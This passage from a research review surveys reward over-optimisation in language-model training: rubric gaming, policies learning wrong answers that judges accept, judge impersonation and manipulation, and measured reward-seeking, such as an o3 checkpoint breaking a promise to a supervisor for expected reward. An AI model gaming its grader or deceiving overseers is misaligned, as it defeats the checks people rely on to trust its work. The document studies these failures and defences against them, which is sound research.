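An experiment with single runs suggests the same. Ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, and changing only the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the policy move further in stages. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method.

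Weighting cannot add labels for answers that the starting model almost never wrote. The method's theoretical error bound reflects this limit, growing in proportion to the largest weight.

### Larger scorers and scorers that reason

Gao and colleagues' reward models were small by current standards and output only a number. Raychev and colleagues tested judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that compare two stories and pick the better one. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave their verdict directly. They trained the gold model, a direct judge with 32 billion parameters, to pick which of two Reddit stories got more votes. They used its labels to train the smaller judges, then used those judges to train policies of up to 8 billion parameters.

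At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on held-out pairs of human stories more often than the direct judges did. Yet policies trained by direct judges reached higher peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. Policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained by direct judges. A version of one reasoning judge from partway through its training, with 79.2% accuracy, also produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

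A larger judge helped, as it had in the 2022 study. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, moving from a 4-billion-parameter direct judge to a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak from 1,488 to 1,719 points. But with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, larger policies peaked sooner: the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130, the 4-billion one at about step 320, and the two smallest near the end. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had almost no effect on when the score peaked, though they measured KL distance instead of training steps.

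The comparison does not show that reasoning was harmful, because the two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods. The gold model may have rated the direct judges' policies too highly, because it was also a direct judge and came from the same model family. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the policies trained by direct judges in 42, close to an even split. The gold ratings also missed obvious repetition. In one run, the best-rated version of the policy opened 94% of its stories with the same line.

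Liu and colleagues report that scorers that judge individual reasoning steps can also be severely over-optimised in reinforcement learning, perhaps because there are too few step-level labels to train them well.

### Rubrics under long training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when a rubric's points are added up in the usual way, an answer that misses a critical criterion can earn the points back on easier ones. For example, a medical answer that leaves out a warning worth five points can make up for it by meeting five one-point criteria for tone and layout.

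Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics with the small model GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy's answers on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health questions with criteria written by physicians. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. If a judge were too strict or too lenient by a constant amount, all its scores would shift equally, so this kind of bias cannot explain why one judge's scores fell while the other's rose.

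The method named in the title ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion is therefore no longer rewarded every time. Peak scores barely changed, but scores fell less afterwards. With half the criteria ignored, the science score ended near 53%, compared with 46% for ordinary training.

A stronger judge can delay or prevent the decline. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. When the training judge newly marked a criterion as met, they counted the credit as false if three leading models all disagreed. On medical questions, the share of new credits that were false rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weaker judge,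 but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to estimate when to stop training without consulting another judge. They give the policy the rubric along with each prompt, then compute how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three reference models' score peaked. The training judge's score didn't indicate when to stop, since it was still rising at or near the end of every run.

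With a weak judge, these curves rise and then fall like those from 2022, but they track training steps instead of KL distance, so they do not test the original formulas. A curve that never falls can also be misleading. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three reference models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The same split appeared on HealthBench, where scores also come from rubrics, so the steady rise in those scores did not reveal the loss.

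## How a policy learns to convince its judge

A language model that judges answers without a reference answer may accept a wrong one that looks right. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from school mathematics. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model with almost five times as many parameters as the policy, accepted the answer.

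When the judge's verdict is the reward, training can teach the policy to write wrong answers that the judge accepts. The policy writes several answers, the judge rejects clumsy errors but accepts polished ones, and the update makes the polished ones more likely. In the next round, a larger share of the policy's errors are ones the judge misses. This loop can raise the judge's scores without improving the answers, whereas over-optimisation of a frozen reward model usually begins with a real improvement.

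### The hidden-answer audit

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied this loop in a form of self-rewarding training, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and scored them from 0 to 1, accepting those that scored at least 0.5. DPO then trained it to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones.

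The audit used 1,319 other questions and compared the model's final answers with the known solutions. Neither the judge nor the training had access to these solutions, so the audit measured accuracy independently of the judge.

On average over three runs, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 71.6% of its answers before training and 93.8% afterwards, while its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat.

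As a control, Zhou kept the algorithm and the data but rewarded answers for matching the known solution. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. With the judge's reward, acceptance rose by 14 points, but accuracy did not improve.

The judge's error rates before training help explain this. It accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, and most answers were wrong, so 72% of the answers it accepted were wrong, as were 97% of those it rejected. If the training pairs had the same mix, about 70% of them ranked one wrong answer above another. Such pairs teach the policy what the judge accepts, but little about arithmetic. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than the earlier ones and neatly structured, with calculation mistakes.

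### The judge–truth gap and its ceiling

The judge–truth gap is the share of answers a judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the false-accept rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts) and $m$ the false-reject rate (the share of correct answers that it rejects). The judge accepts a fraction $a(1-m)$ of all answers correctly and a fraction $(1-a)f$ by mistake. Subtracting $a$ from the total gives

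$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,m.$$

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.209, a false-accept rate of 0.651 and a false-reject rate of 0.036:

$$0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036 = 0.507.$$

In the most conservative of the three runs, training raised the false-accept rate to 0.906 and left the false-reject rate at 0.035. With the average final accuracy of 0.202, the formula gives

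$$0.798 \times 0.906 - 0.202 \times 0.035 = 0.716.$$

The average gap over all three runs was 0.735, or 73.5 percentage points.

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, so that $f = 1$ and $m = 0$. It then equals $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong. This ceiling follows from the arithmetic alone, so the experiments can only show how close training comes to it. Zhou calculated it from the accuracy before training:

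| Policy and task | Accuracy before, % | Ceiling, points | Gap after, points | Wrong answers accepted after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K without reasoning | 20.9 | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K without reasoning | 32.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM-Plus with reasoning | 83.6 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3 | 10.7 | −4.1 | – |

### Normal reasoning and harder problems

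Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low in the main experiment by turning off the models' reasoning mode and asking for only a final answer and a brief trace. The 4-billion-parameter model was right 93% of the time when it solved the problems properly as a judge. The policy therefore performed far below its ability during training and made many errors that the judge could miss.

With normal reasoning, the gap was only 8.6 to 12.5 points, and it did not appear on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The headline result therefore does not apply when a capable model trains on problems it can mostly solve. But the judge can be unreliable even when the gap is small. In a single run on GSM-Plus, a set of modified GSM8K problems, it accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and the gap stayed small because there were few wrong answers.

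The effect also varied between runs. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

On harder tasks, accuracy can be low without any such restriction. Qwen3 1.7B, reasoning normally, solved about 30% of recent programming problems and accepted 45% of its wrong programs, a gap of 27.5 points before any training. Zhou then had the judge choose among up to 16 programs per problem. Going from 1 candidate to 16 widened the gap from 20 to 59 points but raised the share of chosen programs that passed the tests only from 27% to 29%.

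That experiment selected answers without training a policy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did train one, using reinforcement learning on hard competition-style mathematics problems with normal reasoning. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept frozen. Accuracy on held-out problems rose to 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's answers contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

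Wang also used frozen judges, but with much smaller policies that wrote out their steps. The table shows a policy with half a billion parameters, which started at 33% accuracy on GSM8K, after 150 steps with each judge:

| Judge | Accuracy after, % | Acceptance before, % | Acceptance after, % | Gap after, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 2 | 62 | 100 | 98 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 21 | 59 | 94 | 73 |
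| Llama 3.2 3B | 11 | 60 | 91 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 60 | 88 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9 | 68 | 100 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 25 | 57 | 91 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33 | 47 | 58 | 25 |

Within each family, the gap was smaller with the larger judge, but the two judges with 7 billion parameters gave very different results. The policy's accuracy also fell in most cases, so four of the gaps exceed 67 points, the largest gap possible at its starting accuracy. A ceiling calculated before training is reliable only if training does not lower the policy's accuracy.

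In Wang's control, training with known answers raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 points, while training with a judge gave no clear gain, whichever judge was used. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with known answers, so its failure to improve with the judges is not evidence against them. Its decline when trained with the weaker judges does count against those judges.

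### Errors that fool other judges

A policy might simply learn the quirks of one judge, in which case a second judge would catch its errors. Zhou tested this by having other models judge the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers from before and after training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before, % | Wrong answers accepted after, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1 | 90.6 |
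| Qwen3 14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 43.8 | 55.2 |

Every judge became easier to fool, although the policy had trained only against its own judge. Even when a panel accepted an answer only if judges from all three families agreed, it passed more than half of the wrong answers.

The panel failed partly because its members made the same mistakes. All three accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 if their errors had been independent. But independent judges with the same error rates would still have passed 47% of the wrong answers, so most of the failure came from how lenient each judge was.

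Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to plausibility, such as a familiar layout and steps that seem to follow from one another. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible, then so is any voting rule in which an extra vote for an answer can never hurt it, including majority and unanimous votes. Training makes wrong answers look more plausible, so they pass more often under all such rules. The proof assumes that judges share a scale of plausibility and otherwise differ only by chance, which would not hold for a judge that checked the arithmetic.

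Using the panel as the training reward did not help either. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted unanimously rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3 14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

Wang found weaker transfer, and its extent depended on the judge that the policy trained against. Llama 3.2 3B re-scored wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen2.5 judges. Transfer is 0 if Llama was fooled no more than at the start and 1 if it accepted every wrong answer. It was 0.07 to 0.36 for errors from training against the two larger judges. For the smallest judge, it was 0.05 for one policy and below zero for the other.

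### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's ordinary judging prompt already told the judge to solve the problem independently. A stricter version told it to recompute the answer before scoring and to reject the policy's answer when unsure, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-accept rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

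Under this rule, known as commit-first judging, a wrong answer passes only if the judge makes the same mistake. If the judge reaches its answer independently and is correct a fraction $s$ of the time, then

$$f \le 1 - s.$$

With $s = 0.93$, the limit is 7%. The measured rate was lower because two solvers that are both wrong often give different answers. Under the stricter prompt, the rate was ten times the limit, so that judge can't have been solving the problems independently. Either the policy's answer influenced the judge's calculation, or the judge never did one.

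Zhou trained the policy with a version of the reward that hid the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This kept the gap from growing, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

Some of the benefit of having the judge solve the problems first may come from extra thinking. In the repeat experiment with Gemma, a Qwen3 4B judge accepted 62% to 64% of wrong answers when it judged in the usual way, with a limit of 256 tokens. It accepted 1% or less when it solved the problems first, but it then had a limit of 2,048 tokens and reasoning turned on.

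The judge must also be able to solve the task. On the programming problems, answering first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that, across 11 models and 21 sets of tasks, a model's ability to answer questions was only weakly related to its ability to judge answers. The relationship was stronger when the model used its own answer as the reference.

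The judge then grades answers against a standard that includes its own mistakes. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), one task was to write code that reads durations and rejects malformed ones. The judge's own solution accepted some malformed inputs and scored 0.667 on the hidden checks. In one of two runs, the candidates' correctness settled at exactly 0.667, and in the other it ended higher. On a task the judge had solved correctly, the mismatch between its scores and the hidden checks disappeared.

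If the judge is weaker than the policy, another model can help the judge by looking for errors. Kenton and colleagues trained their policy to play two roles, one writing a solution and the other arguing that it was wrong. The solver's reward was the share of judge votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with known answers. It also held up through much more training.

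The critic could exploit the judge too. With no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers limited them to 50 to 150 words. They tested debate only on mathematics and warn that on subjective questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

### When no single answer is right

Like majority voting, commit-first judging depends on being able to tell whether two answers match. A judge that compared its own summary of the beach post with the policy's would have to decide whether the differences matter, and the policy could learn to influence that decision. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work.

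Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested a looser version. Eleven models wrote their own answers before choosing between two other answers, on five datasets with human labels. They agreed with people 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.3% when they did not answer first. Agreement rose from 61.7% to 66.7% on pairs designed to mislead judges, but fell by about a percentage point on conversations and on summaries. The overall gain is much smaller than the improvement in mathematics, though the test used fixed pairs rather than a policy that was learning to fool the judge.

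Better reference answers helped more. With answers from GPT-4o and clear instructions for using them, agreement reached 79.1%, compared with 73.7% for the researchers' own prompt without a reference. References also helped when models judged their own answers in training. Llama 3 8B reached a length-adjusted win rate of 73.1% on AlpacaEval with references from DeepSeek-V3, and 67.5% without them. The researchers' second model, based on Qwen2.5 7B, benefited less on creative tasks. These gains depended on another model's answers, so they do not show that a judge becomes harder to fool by committing to an answer of its own.

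A judge can also commit to criteria instead of an answer. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) includes a simple version for comparison, in which the judge writes four to seven criteria after reading only the prompt. The paper aims to close the gap between such criteria and human-written ones. Committing too rigidly can make judgments worse, as it did in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026), where a judge recorded its evidence and then reached a verdict without seeing the original answers again.

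A policy can appear to meet criteria without actually meeting them, even when the criteria are written in advance. Mahmoud and colleagues classified the 53,447 false credits from their four main runs. In 36%, the answer met only part of a requirement. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted only loosely related content. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges.

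During medical training with the stronger judge, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that required the answer to include something. For criteria that required a claim to be correct or something to be absent, it fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Yang and colleagues say generic criteria such as "well-organized" are easy to exploit, because one formatting habit can satisfy them on every prompt.

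*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then used them to train policies on general requests. Policies exploited every judge that scored answers without reasoning first, including the largest, which had 14 billion parameters. Giving that judge criteria that GPT-OSS-120B had written for each request made it more accurate, but policies still exploited it.

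Using judges that reasoned did not always solve the problem, even though GPT-OSS-120B also gave high scores to the policies trained with them. The researchers read the answers of one such policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found text that manipulated the judge instead of doing the task. That policy still won about 90% of comparisons on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Errors can therefore transfer between judges on open-ended tasks too, so a high score from a second automatic judge may reflect those errors rather than progress.

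### When the model also writes the tasks

In some systems, the model both writes and answers its own training tasks, some of which may have no definite answer. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separate two possible safeguards. A data filter decides which tasks enter training, and a grounded reward scores answers against an outside fact, in this case what a program actually prints.

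Qwen3 4B filled two roles. The proposer wrote Python programs with inputs, and the solver predicted their output. A filter ran each program twice and kept it only if both runs succeeded and gave the same output. The solver's reward was based either on the program's real output or on how many of its 16 answers agreed. The proposer's reward was higher when the solver was less accurate, with accuracy measured against either the program's real output or the output the proposer had claimed.

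The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language with 15 operations on whole numbers, in which every valid program has exactly one output. Before training, accuracy was about 14% for Python and 53% for the tiny language.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python, % correct | Tiny language, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 71 | 61 |
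| Real output | Agreement | On | 67 | 63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 67 | 60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
| Claimed output | Real output | Off | 0.6 | 58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.2 | 38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

With the filter on, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct predictions. Without the filter, every Python run collapsed, even those with a grounded reward, because the proposer had started writing programs whose output could change each time they were executed, which made even the real output an unreliable target. This could not happen in the tiny language, where the solver with a grounded reward stayed near its starting accuracy. The solver rewarded for agreement still got worse there, because its answers converged whether or not they were right.

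Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more than the reward. Their results support this for tasks that can be ambiguous, but the runs lasted at most 700 steps and used one model. Shafayat and colleagues saw majority voting collapse even on ordinary mathematics problems, so agreement can be an unsafe reward even when the tasks are clean. The filter also relies on running the programs, which is an outside check.

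Without the filter, and with the solver rewarded for agreement, Python training collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used real outputs instead of claimed ones. Pu and colleagues suggest that the proposer then wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on a shared wrong answer.

Small leaks in the filter did damage that test accuracy barely reflected. When the filter let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training grew from 16 to 44 points, but test accuracy only slipped from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% with a 20% leak, but fell to 0.4% with a 40% leak. Even without leaks, progress eventually stalled, because late in training fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks qualified for the training pool.

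## Whether biases and habits grow from round to round

Each round of training starts from the policy the previous round produced, so small changes may add up. The policy's answers may become less varied, its existing biases may grow stronger, or it may acquire a new aim, such as getting high scores from whatever grades it. These changes have different causes, and repeated training can produce one without the others.

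### Whether answers become less varied

When developers repeatedly train a generative model on its own output, the output tends to become worse and less varied. This is called model collapse, and it can happen even if nobody selects among the outputs. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found model collapse in language models, and others that prevented it by keeping real data in the training data.

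One cause is chance. Suppose a policy writes 1% of its summaries in an unusual style, and the next policy learns only from 100 of those summaries. The probability that none of the 100 has that style is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the next policy has no examples of the style to learn from, and later policies are unlikely to recover it.

To put a number on this, let $V$ be the chance that two random summaries of the same post have different styles. If each policy exactly reproduces the proportions in the $n$ summaries it learned from, then on average

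$$V_{t+1} = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)V_t.$$

With 100 summaries per round, half the variety is gone after about 69 rounds. The loss is random and favours no particular style, so the expected share of each style stays the same.

A scorer does favour some. Suppose developers sample many answers, keep each one with a probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, and train the next policy to reproduce what they kept. If training does this perfectly and the scorer never changes, then after $t$ rounds

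$$\pi_t(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{t\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the ideal policy from the penalised objective, with $\beta/t$ in place of $\beta$. If the KL penalty is measured from the latest policy in each round, ten rounds therefore lead to the same ideal policy as one round with a tenth of the penalty weight. If the penalty is always measured from the original model instead, the ideal policy is the same in every round, so its biases do not grow.

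If a reward model gives lists a bonus of 0.64 points, and the policy starts out using lists in 20% of its answers, the first round raises that share to 32%, assuming $\beta = 1$ and answers that are otherwise equally good. The share stays at 32% in later rounds if the penalty always refers to the original model, but reaches 86% after five rounds if the reference is updated to the latest model each round.

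Selection can keep quality from decaying, because the average score rises in every round until the remaining answers all score the same. Under the formula, the rate of increase equals the variance of the scores divided by $\beta$, so improvement slows as selection makes the scores less varied. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves this increase for loops in which people choose which outputs to keep. If a scorer chooses them instead, the loop optimises for high scores, even where the scorer is mistaken.

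*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) demonstrates the effect with an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The selection favoured aeroplanes, and the model produced more of them as retraining went on. In other runs, an attacker tampered with the selection. Adding real photographs to the training data brought the model's output closer to the real proportions, but a small amount was not enough to counter the attack.

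The list example shows why a little outside data may not be enough. Suppose each round's training data mixes human-written answers, 20% of which contain lists, with answers selected using the same bonus. The share of the policy's answers that contain lists eventually settles at 84% if human-written answers make up 10% of the data, and at 36% if they make up half.

These calculations assume a fixed scorer, which always pulls the policy towards the answers it scores highest. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses users whose preferences shift towards the outputs they see. If the model trains only on outputs that users selected, the system settles on whichever single option had an early advantage. If a large enough share of the training data is reference data, the system reaches the same balance from any starting point.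 The theory is about people, but a scorer that keeps training on the policy's answers could create a similar feedback loop, reinforcing whichever answers became common first.

A small experiment in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) is consistent with this. Qwen3.5 2B answered questions, mostly about itself, and rated each answer from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria. GRPO then trained the model using those ratings as rewards. The 60 runs were split evenly between two wordings of the rating request. All started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting policies differed greatly. One professed love for the universe, one sounded like a party loyalist, and one wrote in its answer that the answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately, so the cause of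 the divergence remains uncertain.

### Whether an existing trait strengthens

The selection formula also predicts when a trait will spread. Let $q$ be the share of answers to a prompt that have the trait. If each update multiplies an answer's probability by $\exp(\eta r)$ before rescaling, with a small step size $\eta$, the share changes by about

$$\Delta q \approx \eta\,q(1-q)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}\big),$$

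where the last bracket is the difference in average score between answers with and without the trait. A trait can spread without causing the higher scores, as long as it tends to appear in answers that score well for some other reason. It also spreads slowly while it is rare. With the same difference in score, a trait found in half of the answers gains about 25 times as much per step as one found in 1%.

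Without a scorer, answers do not differ in score, so a trait should on average neither grow nor shrink. Roe and colleagues tested this case. They trained language models on a small set of examples to give each model one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism, misanthropy and "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone. Each model then answered requests for advice, and those answers became the training data for the next model. Every new model started from the original model, so the trait could pass on only through the answers.

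GPT-4o mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than the score of the first model they had given the trait.

In most runs, the trait faded or held steady. With enough data, bliss lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples and each later one from 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 initial examples it nearly disappeared by the sixth round. The growth was also hard to reproduce. When the researchers kept the first model and changed only the random numbers used afterwards, growth recurred in none of ten repeats for superstitious optimism and in five of ten for flattery. When they also retrained the first model, growth did not recur in any case they tested.

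Roe and colleagues got similar results when the models wrote free-form documents: a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. When a trait did grow, the text usually got worse. For example, one model with a superstitious trait ended up writing mostly lucky emojis. These experiments are good evidence that a bias does not keep growing merely because a model trains on text that contains it.

Roe and colleagues cite three studies by other researchers in which training amplified a model's biases. They report that Ren and colleagues proved in 2024 that repeated training strengthens biases a model already has, and confirmed this for answer length in an experiment with DPO. In a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues, a political bias grew as GPT-2, an early language model, trained on its own articles. In the third study, by Xu and colleagues, language models trained on their own output became more fluent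 but also preferred their own writing more strongly.

These findings may be compatible. Roe and colleagues added traits that the original model mostly lacked, so restarting from that model pulled each new model away from those traits. The original model may already tend to write long answers, in which case a restart would bring that tendency back.

Preference training was the main exception in Roe and colleagues' own experiments. In each round they continued DPO from the latest model, with the previous model's answers as winners and the original model's as losers. This set-up imitated users who always prefer the newer model, and no scorer chose the winners. Traits grew over a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. The answers mostly stayed coherent, although sentences became much shorter.

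Variety, measured by how widely a model spreads its probability over possible continuations, initially increased as the trait grew. It fell in the runs where the answers lost much of their coherence.

Restarting every round from the original model almost always prevented the growth. With one combination of settings the trait still grew, but only through the second round. The overall result agrees with the calculation about moving references, because in the continued runs DPO measured its penalty from the model at the start of each round. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another.

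Two methods for training without new labels resemble the continued runs. Mutual-Taught trains its reward model to score the newer policy's answers higher, and temporal self-rewarding often uses the original model's answers as the rejected ones. Both also use a scorer, which can keep a harmful trait out of the winning answers if it scores the trait low enough. If it scores the trait highly, it reinforces the trait further. Self-rewarding training, for instance, more than doubled the length of the policy's answers in two rounds.

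The reassuring results therefore apply poorly to loops with a learned scorer, because a scorer introduces the difference in score that those experiments lacked. The experiments also used small datasets, two model families and only 12 test questions per trait.

### Whether the policy starts to aim at the grader

A policy can earn high scores through habit, such as writing lists because training reinforced them, without any notion of a grader. A reward-seeking policy acts on what it believes its grader rewards, so it would stop writing lists if it came to believe that the grader penalised them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader, which can be a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor.

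The two kinds of policy behave alike as long as the grader rewards what developers want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created conflicts between what the grader favours and what someone else wants. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader favoured one coding style and users favoured the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents did not describe how AI models respond to these preferences, so that the model could not simply imitate the behaviour.

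Let $R_1$ be the share of answers in a given style when the grader favours it and users oppose it, and $R_2$ the share when the preferences are swapped. The measure is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means the model favours the grader. The documents have to mention both parties because a model that learns only what the grader likes may treat it as what users like too. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified each model's target on short programming tasks.

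They then applied it to checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and leadership. For documents with conflicts between other parties, the results changed little over the run.

Another test used a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing and leaders who want honesty, and the other set swapped what the grader rewards with what the leaders want.

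| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing, % | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty, % | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was therefore much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. It kept the promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it had not simply become less honest. In its written reasoning, it often openly gave the expected reward as its motive.

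Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break the promise far less often than before. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. That would affect both copies, so it does not explain the difference between them.

Training a model to cheat made it more reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, with versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On average, the unmodified model shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points, compared with 86 after training to cheat.

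*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. This was one person's course project, so it is limited evidence against the o3 result, but it gives a reason not to expect every such run to produce reward-seeking.

*Physics of RL* offers a simple mathematical model of when a policy might learn to reason about the grader. For each kind of task, the policy can either do this or use skills specific to the task. Training reinforces whichever approach earns more reward, and the policy gets better at the approach it uses. On a single kind of task, the policy can come to rely on reasoning about the grader if that approach works better from the start or improves faster.

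Training a policy on more kinds of task makes it more likely to end up relying on reasoning about the grader rather than on ordinary skills, if that reasoning transfers between kinds of task at least as well as those skills do and gives an initial advantage on average. The less often the policy reasons about the grader at the start, the more varied its training must be for this to happen.

The model assumes that task skills do not help a policy that reasons about the grader, and that every answer clearly belongs to one approach or the other. *Physics of RL* calls such assumptions unrealistic. Useful abilities can also spread for the same reason. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic carries over between tasks, although it has nothing to do with pleasing a grader.

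Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. It defines measurable quantities for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test explanations that had mostly been verbal. The team verified the framework in experiments with different reinforcement learning pipelines and models. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

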